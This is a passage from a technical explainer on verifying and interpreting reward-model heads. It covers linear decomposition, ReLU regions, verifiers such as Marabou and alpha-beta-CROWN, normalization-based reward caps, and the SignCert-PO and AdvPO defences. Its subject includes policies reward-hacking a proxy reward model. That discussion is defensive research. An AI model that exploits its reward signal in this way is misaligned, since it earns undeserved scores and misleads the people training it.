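A linear head has the same coefficients everywhere. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf treats the weight vector w as a direction in hidden-state space and measures everything along it. The hidden state is a sum: each layer of the transformer adds one output from its attention part and one from its feed-forward part to the initial embedding. Leaving aside the final normalization, the reward is therefore a sum as well:

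r = w·e + Σ (w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + b

Here e is the embedding, and aₗ and mₗ are the attention and feed-forward outputs of layer l. A model with 32 layers has 65 contributions and a constant. Projecting the partial sum after each layer onto w also shows where a preference forms. In Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the better and worse response reached half its final size about 90 percent of the way through the layers. The last feed-forward output was among the ten largest contributions in at least 99 percent of pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness.

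These contributions can differ greatly from the effects of swapping components between responses. In one helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward output contributed 5.6 points to the gap, but swapping it had almost no effect, while swapping the first layer's feed-forward output changed the reward by 30. Later layers depend on early ones, so the exact account of the head explains little about how the backbone computed its hidden state.

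ArmoRM's direction varies with the prompt, because its gating network weights the 19 scores according to the prompt. If score k has weight vector wₖ and gets weight αₖ(x) for prompt x, the effective direction is Σ αₖ(x) wₖ, apart from a fixed linear correction. Nadaf's library offers the average of the 19 vectors for rough summaries and the full set for detailed work. It does not combine the gate and the vectors into one vector, because any single direction would be wrong for some prompts. The gate does not depend on the response, so all responses to one prompt share a direction, and a comparison between them can still be exact.

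Nadaf calls the method "incompatible by design" with truly nonlinear heads, since they have no fixed w to project onto. Regions partly solve this problem for ReLU heads, because within one region the gradient WᵀDv takes the place of w, and the same sum splits the reward among the backbone's components. Two responses with different patterns would have different gradients, so comparing them would again require adding up contributions along a path.

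### Giving the coefficients a meaning

The inputs to a real reward head are thousands of hidden-state coordinates, rather than the toy head's accuracy and length, so a reader can't interpret a coefficient of −0.3 on coordinate 2,017. A possible remedy is to find directions that represent meaningful concepts and measure the gradient along them. If u is a direction for verbosity, the dot product of the gradient and u is the change in reward per unit of verbosity within the region. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct hidden states as sums of a few learned features, can supply many such directions at once, with some reconstruction error.

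The change in reward along a named direction can be computed exactly, but the name may be unreliable and needs separate evidence. Nadaf derived directions for six concepts from contrasting examples and compared them with Skywork's w. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both directions pointed towards higher reward, with cosines of 0.261 and 0.245. The two directions probably share a component that has little to do with either name. In a separate test of only two pairs, the model scored confident wording lower than hedged wording.

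### From one region to the others

A region's formula can fail completely outside that region. Sudjianto and colleagues measured this by applying individual local models to all the training data. In a network that separates two concentric circles of points, the model for the second-largest region had an AUC of 0.92 inside the region and 0.50 overall, no better than chance. On the credit data, many local models did better overall than in their own regions, because the models had similar coefficients.

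Agreement among many regions does not prove that an input has the same effect everywhere. Sudjianto and colleagues suggest that an input has an increasing effect if its coefficient is positive in all the local models they plot. Those plots omit regions with only one example or only one outcome, and the extraction finds only regions that contain training data. In the toy head, someone who sampled responses only from region 100 would conclude that accuracy always raises the reward, which is false in the neighboring region 110.

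## How verifiers prove a property for every input in a region

A verifier proves a property by showing that no input violates it. Each query consists of a network g, a set Z of inputs, and a set F of forbidden outputs, and the verifier searches for an input z in Z with g(z) in F. If it finds one, the query is satisfiable (SAT), and anyone can confirm this by running the network on z. If no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds on all of Z.

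Z and F are usually defined by linear inequalities. For the toy head, let Z be the unit square and F be the set of rewards above 2. The property is true because the toy reward ranges from 0 to 2 on the square. Some methods need more work than others to prove it.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) divides verification methods into two families. Constraint-based methods write the network and the property as a system of constraints and solve it. They are complete, which means they always reach SAT or UNSAT given enough time. Abstraction-based methods push the whole input set through the network at once, using a simple shape that contains every value the network can produce. They are sound, which means they never declare a false property proved. But the shape may also contain values the network cannot produce, in which case the answer may be "unknown".

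Interval arithmetic is the simplest abstraction. It tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity.

| Unit | Input to the unit | Range of the input | Range of the output | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
| 2 | x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 | [−1.5, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [−1.5, 0] |
| 3 | x₂ − 0.8 | [−0.8, 0.2] | [0, 0.2] | [0, 0.8] |

Adding the contributions gives a range of [−1.5, 2.8]. A reward of 2.8 would require x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 with unit 2 off, but unit 2 is on at that point. Interval arithmetic still includes 2.8 because it treats the units as if they had separate inputs. It can prove that the reward never exceeds 3, but not whether the reward ever exceeds 2.

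The intervals also show that only units 2 and 3 are unstable. The interval for a unit's input is exact in the first hidden layer. If the box has center c and extends ε from it in each coordinate, unit i is unstable when |wᵢ·c + bᵢ| < ε‖wᵢ‖₁, where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Finding the unstable units of a 1,024-unit head therefore takes one pass over its weights.

### Visiting every linear region

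*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) presents a verifier that moves between neighbouring regions, much as Gaines and Bi's program does. It stays inside Z and flips only the units whose hyperplanes cut through Z, since no other unit can switch there. It uses linear programming to find the exact lowest and highest output in each region it reaches.

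| Pattern | Lowest reward in the square | Highest reward in the square |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2 |
| 110 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 101 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 111 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

For the toy head, the four regions give the exact range [0, 2], which proves the property. A verifier can use the same walk through the regions to check other properties, such as whether the output always rises with a given input, or to find the smallest change that pushes the output past a threshold.

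Xu and colleagues tested the method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. It has 300 ReLU units in six layers and chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. They tested properties II, III and IV, each of which restricts how a network may rank the advisories on a bounded set of inputs. For properties III and IV, the program identified every violating network after visiting a single region. For property II, it identified most of the violating networks within 10,000 regions.

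The search can stop as soon as it finds a violation, but it must visit every region in Z to prove the property. The ACAS Xu networks also have only five inputs, while a reward head has thousands. Xu and colleagues' other test network is shaped more like a reward head, with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 20 units. It recognizes handwritten digits, and they checked whether slightly altering the pixels of 50 images could change its answer. When each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by at most 0.01, the program found failures for 11 images. With a limit of 0.05, it often found a failure in the starting region, but for some images it visited more than 10,000 regions before finding one.

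The walk can't skip a region, even one whose rewards are obviously far below the threshold. It works best on small boxes, or when the user wants to know what the network does in every region.

### Encoding each unit with a binary variable

Mixed-integer programming describes all the regions in one optimization problem. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives the standard encoding and proves it exact. Let s be the input to an unstable unit and z its output, and suppose that s always lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The encoding adds a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

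z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ s − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the third constraint forces z to be 0 and the second then requires s ≤ 0, so the unit is off. If δ = 1, the fourth constraint gives z ≤ s, which together with the second makes z equal to s. The first then requires s ≥ 0, so the unit is on. The constraints therefore allow exactly the pairs with z = ReLU(s). A stable unit needs no binary variable.

The toy head needs two binary variables, δ₂ and δ₃. For unit 3, with l = −0.8 and u = 0.2, the last two constraints become z₃ ≤ 0.2δ₃ and z₃ ≤ x₂ − 0.8δ₃. A solver then maximizes 2x₁ − 3z₂ + 4z₃ and returns 2.

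The limits l and u must be correct. Setting u = 0.1 for unit 3, for example, would exclude every response longer than 0.9 from the encoding, so the resulting "proof" would not cover them. Limits that are too wide keep the encoding exact but slow the solver down. Solvers usually start by letting each δ take any value from 0 to 1, which gives a rough bound, and then search for the exact answer. The toy head's rough upper bound is 2.4 with the correct limits, but 21.4 with limits of −10 and 10 for unit 3.

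In the worst case the solver has to consider every combination of the binary variables. If it stops early, its current upper bound is still valid but may be too high to prove the property.

### Reluplex and Marabou

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead puts off deciding whether each unit is on or off. Earlier specialized tools could handle only very small networks, for example with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, which keeps a tentative value for every variable and adjusts the values until all the constraints hold. Each ReLU unit gets one variable for its input, s, and one for its output, z, and their tentative values may temporarily break the rule z = ReLU(s).

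Suppose the program must check whether the toy reward can reach 2.5. It might try x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5, z₂ = 0 and z₃ = 0.2, which gives a reward of 2.8. But the input to unit 3 is then −0.3, so its output z₃ should be 0. Lowering z₃ to 0 reduces the reward to 2, which is below 2.5. The program could instead keep z₃ at 0.2 and raise the input to 0.2 by setting x₂ to 1. The input to unit 2 then becomes 0.5, so z₂ must also rise to 0.5, and the reward falls to 1.3.

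When such repairs don't settle the question, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off. Katz and colleagues found that many units never needed a split, although n units can still require up to 2ⁿ cases. They proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

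Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that uses a different procedure, DeepSoI, by default. DeepSoI adds up how far the tentative values are from satisfying the ReLU rules and tries to minimize the total. A total of zero means the program has found a real counterexample. Otherwise, the program splits on the unit it estimates has the largest effect on the total. After each split, Marabou recalculates the range of every unit's input, which often makes more units stable. It can also pass the whole problem to Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, because the two programs do well on different problems.

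### Bound propagation and the triangle relaxation

Bound propagation avoids deciding whether an unstable unit is on or off by replacing the ReLU with straight-line limits. Between l and u, the graph of ReLU is a line with one bend. The smallest convex shape that contains it is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which three inequalities describe:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u(s − l) / (u − l)

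Gokavarapu shows that letting δ take any value from 0 to 1 in the binary encoding produces exactly this triangle. For the toy head, the upper edges are z₂ ≤ 0.25(x₁ + x₂) and z₃ ≤ 0.2x₂. A linear program with these triangles gives a reward range of [−0.6, 2.4]. The upper limit occurs at (1, 0.5), where the triangle allows z₃ to be 0.1 although the true output is 0. Unit 3 has an output weight of 4, so this error adds 0.4 to the bound.

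Solving a linear program for every bound is slow in a large network. Bound propagation keeps just one lower line and one upper line per unit and substitutes them backwards until the bound depends only on the network's inputs. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, give the lower line as z ≥ αs, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Unit 2 has a negative output weight, so an upper bound on the toy reward uses its lower line:

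r ≤ 2x₁ − 3α(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) + 0.8x₂ = (2 − 3α)x₁ + (0.8 − 3α)x₂ + 4.5α

The largest value on the unit square depends on α. With α = 0 the bound is 2.8, no better than interval arithmetic, and with α = 1 it is 4.5. The best choice, α = 4/15, gives 2.4, the same as the linear program. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes, which the verifier adjusts automatically.

Even the best slopes leave the bound at 2.4. The triangle's upper edge is furthest from the ReLU at s = 0, where the gap is −lu / (u − l), or 0.16 for unit 3. A smaller box makes the gap smaller, but in a deep network errors from one layer carry into the next. Treating each unit separately limits how tight the bounds can be, so some methods add inequalities that involve several units at once. These take a lot of computation, and Shmuel and Katz add them only for a few selected units. On networks that recognize handwritten digits,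 this helped Marabou solve 49 percent more queries and reduced its running time by 17 percent.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines quick bounds with splitting. The program first bounds the output over the whole input set. If the bound doesn't prove the property and the program finds no counterexample, it picks an unstable unit and creates two branches, one with the unit on and one with it off. It recalculates the bounds in each branch, drops any branch where they prove the property, and splits the others again. The search ends when no branches remain or when it finds a counterexample.

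For the toy head, the starting upper bound is 2.4. If the program splits on unit 3, z₃ is 0 in the off branch, so the reward is 2x₁ − 3z₂, at most 2. In the on branch, z₃ equals x₂ − 0.8, and the bound falls to 1.8. Both bounds are within the limit, so one split proves the property even though unit 2 is still unstable. If the program splits on unit 2 first, the bound in the off branch stays at 2.4, and that branch needs another split on unit 3.

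| Method | Range proved for the reward |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−1.5, 2.8] |
| Triangles, no split | [−0.6, 2.4] |
| Triangles, split on unit 2 | [0, 2.4] |
| Triangles, split on unit 3 | [−0.4, 2] |
| Triangles, split on both units | [0, 2] |

The two units affect different ends of the range because their output weights have opposite signs. When the program maximizes the reward, a unit with a negative output weight takes the lowest output its triangle allows. This output is exact because the lower edges of the triangle are the ReLU itself. In a head with one hidden layer, only unstable units with positive output weights can therefore loosen the upper bound, and only those with negative weights can loosen the lower bound. Proving an upper bound never requires splitting the units with negative weights, but the number of branches can still be exponential in the number of unstable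 units with positive weights.

According to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), α,β-CROWN first runs an adversarial attack, which uses optimization to search for an input that violates the property. If the attack fails, α,β-CROWN tries bound propagation without any splits, and only then starts branch and bound. α,β-CROWN runs on graphics processors, whereas Marabou runs on ordinary processors.

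### Better splits and reuse of earlier work

The toy example needs one split or two depending on which unit is split first, and in a larger network a poor early choice can multiply the number of splits. The usual rule in α,β-CROWN makes a shortlist of units, tries a split on each and keeps the most promising. Davis and colleagues look two splits ahead, but only near the top of the search tree, where a choice affects the most branches. In Marabou, they score a split by a·b / (a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of units that become stable in the two branches. A split that stabilizes five units in each branch scores about 2.3, while one that stabilizes nine in one branch and one in the other scores about 0.8.

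The gains depended on the problem. On a benchmark of 235 queries about broad sets of inputs, Marabou solved 47 instead of 30. On networks from computer systems, combining lookahead with a different base rule raised the number solved from 82 to 94 out of 120. Results for handwritten digits changed little. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved at most one more query per benchmark but made queries that needed branch and bound 15 to 24 percent faster. Lookahead itself takes time, so it can slow down easy queries. In Marabou, the solving time for one hard query fell from 538 seconds to 66, while the time for an easy one rose from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

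Some verifiers split the input box by cutting it in half along one coordinate. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) shows how this can fail with the network x + ReLU(y − x), which computes the larger of x and y. For inputs between 0 and 1 the output never exceeds 1, but halving the box always leaves a piece in which the ReLU is unstable and the bound is above 1. A single cut along the line y = x solves the problem. On the ACAS Xu networks, hyperplane cuts needed fewer subproblems than coordinate cuts in 94 percent of cases, and in one case reduced the number of verified subproblems from 33,000 to 64. However, the new method was faster in only 12 percent of cases because it solves linear programs to make each cut. Coordinate cuts are a poor fit for a reward head, since cutting each of 4,096 coordinates once would create 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ boxes.

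Verifiers can also save work when they answer similar queries. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record each combination of on and off units that the search has ruled out. A later query can reuse these conflicts if its input set and its forbidden set both lie within those of the earlier query. For example, the search for toy rewards above 2 rules out the branch with unit 3 on. A later search for rewards above 2.2 can skip that branch, but a search for rewards above 1.9 can't, because its forbidden set is larger.

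Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou and used it to find how far an image's pixels could change before the predicted digit changed. The average time fell from 316 seconds to 234, and the program finished 185 of 1,000 images within the time limit, up from 160. In a spacecraft docking task that required repeated splits of the input set, verification was 1.92 times as fast. An audit that tries several reward thresholds, or several sizes of box around the same hidden state, would also produce related queries.

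### Proofs that a separate program can check

A counterexample is easy to confirm, but an UNSAT answer is reliable only if the verifier searched correctly. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) notes that verifiers are complex programs that may contain bugs and usually work with rounded numbers. Some verifiers therefore produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check.

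The proof that the toy reward never exceeds 2 has two cases. Each case needs only a few inequalities, and the certificate gives a multiplier for each inequality. Unit 1 is on throughout the square, so the reward is 2x₁ − 3z₂ + 4z₃.

| Case | Multipliers and inequalities | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 off | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1), 3 × (−z₂ ≤ 0), 4 × (z₃ ≤ 0) | 2x₁ − 3z₂ + 4z₃ ≤ 2 |
| Unit 3 on | 2 × (x₂ ≤ 1), 1 × (−z₂ ≤ 0), 2 × (x₁ + x₂ − z₂ ≤ 1.5), 4 × (z₃ − x₂ ≤ −0.8) | 2x₁ − 3z₂ + 4z₃ ≤ 1.8 |

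The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, does the multiplication and addition with exact fractions, and checks that the two cases cover every input. None of this requires a search. A certificate can also show that a violation is impossible. Adding r ≥ 2.1 to the first case, in the form −r ≤ −2.1, makes the left sides cancel and leaves 0 ≤ −0.1, which is false. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution.

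Gokavarapu's December 2025 paper gives exact checkers for both kinds of certificate. It also proves that a contradiction among inequalities in d variables needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, however many inequalities the verifier has generated. The paper contains worked examples but no experiments. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check one certificate grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the numbers.

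A full proof needs a certificate for every final branch. Marabou can already produce such proofs as trees that follow its search. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and so the size of the tree, can grow exponentially with the number of units. Marabou's proofs also include many intermediate facts, such as tighter ranges for individual units. Isac and colleagues trace which of these facts the final contradictions use and delete the rest. On average, their best method made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent, depending on the benchmark, but verification took 7 to 20 percent longer.

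The checker still does not test whether the inequalities describe the right head and input set. To catch an encoding mistake, someone would have to rebuild the inequalities from the head's weights and the specification.

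## What can be proved when the reward head is linear

A linear head has a single linear region, so short formulas give its highest and lowest scores, and a verifier doesn't need to search. The formulas follow from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·v| ≤ ‖w‖‖v‖, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, with equality when v points along w or directly against it. If a hidden state z can move by any vector of length up to e, the score w·z + b can change by at most e‖w‖, and a move of length e along w changes it by exactly that much.

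### A cap that holds for every text

Many transformers end with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. After the division by root-mean-square size, it also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale γᵢ. Let a be the vector before this step, with d coordinates, and let u be the vector after the division but before the scaling. Then

‖u‖² = Σ aᵢ² / ((1/d) Σ aᵢ²) = d

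so u has length √d whatever the text. The head receives zᵢ = γᵢuᵢ, and its score is

r = Σ wᵢγᵢuᵢ + b = (w ⊙ γ)·u + b

where w ⊙ γ is the vector with coordinates wᵢγᵢ. By Cauchy–Schwarz,

|r| ≤ √d ‖w ⊙ γ‖ + |b|

For example, if w = (3, 4), γ = (1, 0.5) and b = 0, then w ⊙ γ = (3, 2), which has length 3.61, and the cap is √2 × 3.61 = 5.10. Programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This makes u slightly shorter, so the cap still holds. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) includes that constant and bounds the length of z by √d times the largest scale. Applied to a reward head, this bound gives a simpler but looser cap of √d · max|γᵢ| · ‖w‖, which is 7.07 in the example.

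The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes this as a projection onto the vectors whose coordinates sum to zero, followed by the same rescaling to length √d. The coordinates of u then sum to zero, so subtracting the average coordinate of w ⊙ γ from every coordinate of w ⊙ γ leaves the score unchanged and gives a smaller cap. In the example, (3, 2) becomes (0.5, −0.5) and the cap falls to 1. If LayerNorm adds a learned offset, the offset's dot product with w is added to the constant b.

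This cap applies to every prompt and response, including text written to fool the model. The proof needs no assumption about the rest of the backbone, because the last step puts every hidden state in the set the proof covers. The bias cancels when two responses are compared, so their scores can differ by at most 2√d ‖w ⊙ γ‖.

But the cap may lie far above any reward that real text receives. A response could reach it only if u pointed exactly along w ⊙ γ, in which case the hidden state could encode nothing else about the text. If u pointed in a random direction instead, the score would have a standard deviation of ‖w ⊙ γ‖ around b. With 4,096 coordinates, as in Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, the cap is 64 standard deviations above b. Real hidden states are not random, so this is only a rough gauge. A developer could compute the cap from the weights and compare it with observed scores.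 For the Skywork model, Nadaf found average gaps between better and worse responses of 4.5 to 9.4 points, depending on the category. The result rules out unlimited rewards, but a policy can still hack the reward and earn undeserved scores far below the cap.

### How far two hidden states can move

Suppose the head prefers response 1 to response 2, with hidden states z₁ and z₂. The margin is w·(z₁ − z₂), which must stay positive for the preference to survive. If each hidden state can shift by a vector of length up to e, the first score can fall by e‖w‖ and the second can rise by e‖w‖. The preference therefore survives every such pair of shifts exactly when

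w·(z₁ − z₂) > 2e‖w‖

With w = (3, 4) again and z₁ − z₂ = (1, 0.5), the margin is 3 + 2 = 5 and ‖w‖ is also 5, so the preference is safe for any e below 0.5. At e = 0.5, the worst case moves z₁ by (−0.3, −0.4) and z₂ by (0.3, 0.4). Then z₁ − z₂ becomes (0.4, −0.3) and the scores tie.

If each coordinate can move by up to e, the condition uses the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7, in place of ‖w‖. The limit on e falls to 5/14, or about 0.36, because the corners of a square lie further out than a circle of the same radius. Adding the same shift to both hidden states never changes the preference, because the shift cancels.

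The largest safe shift, w·(z₁ − z₂) / (2‖w‖), is more informative than the margin alone. Multiplying w by ten makes every margin ten times larger but leaves the safe shift unchanged, because no preference has become harder to reverse. The safe shift is still a distance between hidden states, and how far a change of wording moves a hidden state depends on the backbone.

### How far the head's weights can move

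The weights may be wrong, because training estimates them from a limited number of comparisons. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate how large an error in the weights can be before it flips the sign of a training signal. Their method, SignCert-PO, builds on Dr.GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples K responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score to get its advantage, A. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error that flips the sign changes the response's probability in the wrong direction.

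With a linear head, the bias cancels and the advantage of response j is

Aⱼ = w·(zⱼ − z̄)

where z̄ is the group's average hidden state. Changing the weights from w to w + δ adds δ·(zⱼ − z̄) to the advantage. That term is at most ‖δ‖‖zⱼ − z̄‖ in size, and it is largest when δ points along zⱼ − z̄ or against it. The sign therefore cannot change until ‖δ‖ reaches

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖zⱼ − z̄‖

which Ono and colleagues call the certified sign-preservation radius. It also equals ‖w‖ times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and zⱼ − z̄, so it can never exceed ‖w‖. A response has a small radius if most of what sets it apart from the group has nothing to do with the reward.

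SignCert-PO then sets a limit τ on the weight error and replaces each advantage with its worst case within that limit, Aⱼ(1 − τ/Δⱼ). The table shows this calculation for a made-up group of three responses with w = (3, 4) and τ = 1.

| Response | zⱼ − z̄ | Advantage | Radius | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.25) | 2.5 | 4.47 | 1.94 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 2.0 | 0.89 | −0.24 |
| 3 | (−2.5, 0.75) | −4.5 | 1.72 | −1.89 |

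Responses 1 and 2 have similar advantages, but response 2 has a much smaller radius. Its adjusted advantage is negative, so training makes it slightly less likely instead of more likely. In practice, Ono and colleagues set τ at a chosen quantile of the radii in each batch. At the 0.4 quantile, about 40 percent of the responses have their updates reversed. The certificate does not support these reversals, because a small radius means that a small error could flip the sign but does not prove that the sign is wrong, and the quantile does not estimate the actual error.

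The certificate covers only errors in the head's weights. It holds the hidden states fixed, so it does not cover changes to the text or errors in the backbone. Ono and colleagues also prove that the radius for the head is never smaller than a first-order estimate of the radius for all the model's parameters. A smaller error spread across the whole model may therefore flip a sign that is certified against errors in the head.

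### Experiments with SignCert-PO

The experiments used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy reward model. Each policy was then trained against the proxy, and the gold model evaluated the results. The gold model was Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The policies came from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families of language models. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and following general instructions (AlpacaFarm).

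Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with plain Dr.GRPO and three other defenses. Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) trains several reward models and lowers the reward where they disagree. Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) discourages responses that the original policy would be unlikely to generate. AdvPO optimizes against a pessimistic version of the head. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold model rated the policy's response above a reference response.

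| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
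| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six columns, but only its leads for Pythia 1B and for Qwen 1.5B on AlpacaFarm are clearly larger than the variation between runs. Several of the competing results come from a single run. Ono and colleagues wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO because they found no public code, and they chose every method's settings by its win rate on the evaluation prompts. At least for Pythia 1B, the ranking did not depend on using the gold model as the judge. When Gemma-3-27B judged the same policies, SignCert-PO won 43.7 percent of the time, AdvPO 25.1 percent and Dr.GRPO 13.3 percent.

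SignCert-PO's 39-point lead over Dr.GRPO on Pythia 1B comes mostly from Dr.GRPO's decline after its peak. Dr.GRPO peaked at 55.8 percent, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1 percent and stayed close to that. Stopping Dr.GRPO at its peak would have closed most of the gap, although a developer without a gold model would have trouble recognizing that point. SignCert-PO still needs the usual penalty for drifting from the original policy, because the gold reward collapsed under both methods when the penalty was very small.

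Another test replaced the radius with |Aⱼ| / ‖w‖, which measures tolerance to shifts in the hidden states instead of the weights. Since ‖w‖ is the same for every response, this version discounts responses with small advantages. It reached 54.3 percent on Pythia 1B, against 60.0 percent for the full method. Most of the improvement over Dr.GRPO therefore came from discounting near-average responses, which a developer could do without any certificate.

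The radius did predict sensitivity to some errors that the proof does not cover. When Ono and colleagues added random noise to all of the reward model's parameters, responses with a larger radius kept their signs more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72. For noise in the input embeddings, the correlation was 0.67. These are averages over random noise, so they are weak evidence about text that a policy has found by searching for high scores.

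### Using the training data to estimate the error

SignCert-PO treats an error in any direction as equally plausible. A head that has seen many comparisons involving accuracy and few involving humor, though, should have more reliable weights for accuracy. AdvPO, which Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) present in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, uses the training data to make this distinction. It adds up the hidden states of all the training responses in a matrix

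M = λI + Σ z zᵀ

where λ is a small positive constant and I is the identity matrix. It then assumes that the error δ in the weights satisfies δᵀMδ ≤ B² for some number B. This describes an ellipsoid that is narrow in directions the training data covered well and wide in the others. By a version of Cauchy–Schwarz, the resulting error in a response's score is at most

B √(zᵀM⁻¹z)

If M is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, the error is at most 0.1B for the hidden state (1, 0), whose direction was common in the training data, and at most B for (0, 1), whose direction was not.

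AdvPO applies this bound to the average difference between the policy's responses and a set of reference responses, and trains the policy against the least favorable head in the ellipsoid. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 and people, it beat ordinary PPO on 75 percent of TL;DR prompts and lost on 18 percent. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it won 31 percent, lost 20 percent and tied the rest. Part of the gain came from the reference responses, since against a version of PPO that also used them, AdvPO won 55 percent of the TL;DR comparisons and lost 39 percent.

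The inequality is exact for a given B, but B itself is less well justified. Zhang, Ton and colleagues derive B by assuming an infinitely wide network, and they drop a constant from the final bound. AdvPO also requires the hidden states of the reward model's training data, which developers who download a reward model may not have. SignCert-PO requires only the head and the policy's current responses.

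A Bayesian method replaces the hard limit with a probability distribution over weights, usually a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the trained weights using the curvature of the training loss. If H is the curvature matrix, the score for hidden state z has standard deviation √(zᵀH⁻¹z). Ono and colleagues show that when distances are measured using H, their radius is the number of standard deviations between the advantage and zero. If the bell curve is accurate, the advantage of a response with a radius of 2 has a 2.3 percent chance of having the wrong sign. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses the same approximation to choose which comparisons to show human judges.

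A developer can also reduce the reward according to its uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive the size of this reduction in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. If the reward follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the pessimistic reward is μ − σ²/(2β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original policy. With μ = 5, σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the reward falls to 4. They stress that this helps only if σ reflects the model's true uncertainty.

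These methods all place the uncertainty in the head. Zhang, Ton and colleagues defend this by arguing that the backbone learned general representations from vast amounts of text, while the head depends entirely on the preference data. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. They keep the backbone fixed during reinforcement learning and update the scoring head and a small added module.

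*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that the results also depend on the backbone. A Bayesian linear head on a fixed backbone scored best in most settings, but it did much better on a backbone already trained for reward modeling. It scored worse than methods that also adjusted the backbone when the backbone was general-purpose. If the hidden states leave out something that matters to people, no choice of head weights can recover it, and an uncertainty estimate based only on those weights will not reflect the omission.

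## Checking monotonicity and preferences between two responses

In a linear head, the sign of an input's weight determines whether raising that input can lower the reward. A ReLU head gives the same input different weights in different regions, and some of them may have the wrong sign. The toy head has this fault, since raising accuracy from 0.8 to 1 while length stays at 0.75 lowers the reward from 1.45 to 1.25.

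A head g is monotone in a chosen set A of inputs if raising those inputs, while the others stay fixed, never lowers the score:

g(z) ≤ g(z′) whenever zᵢ ≤ z′ᵢ for every i in A and zᵢ = z′ᵢ for every other i

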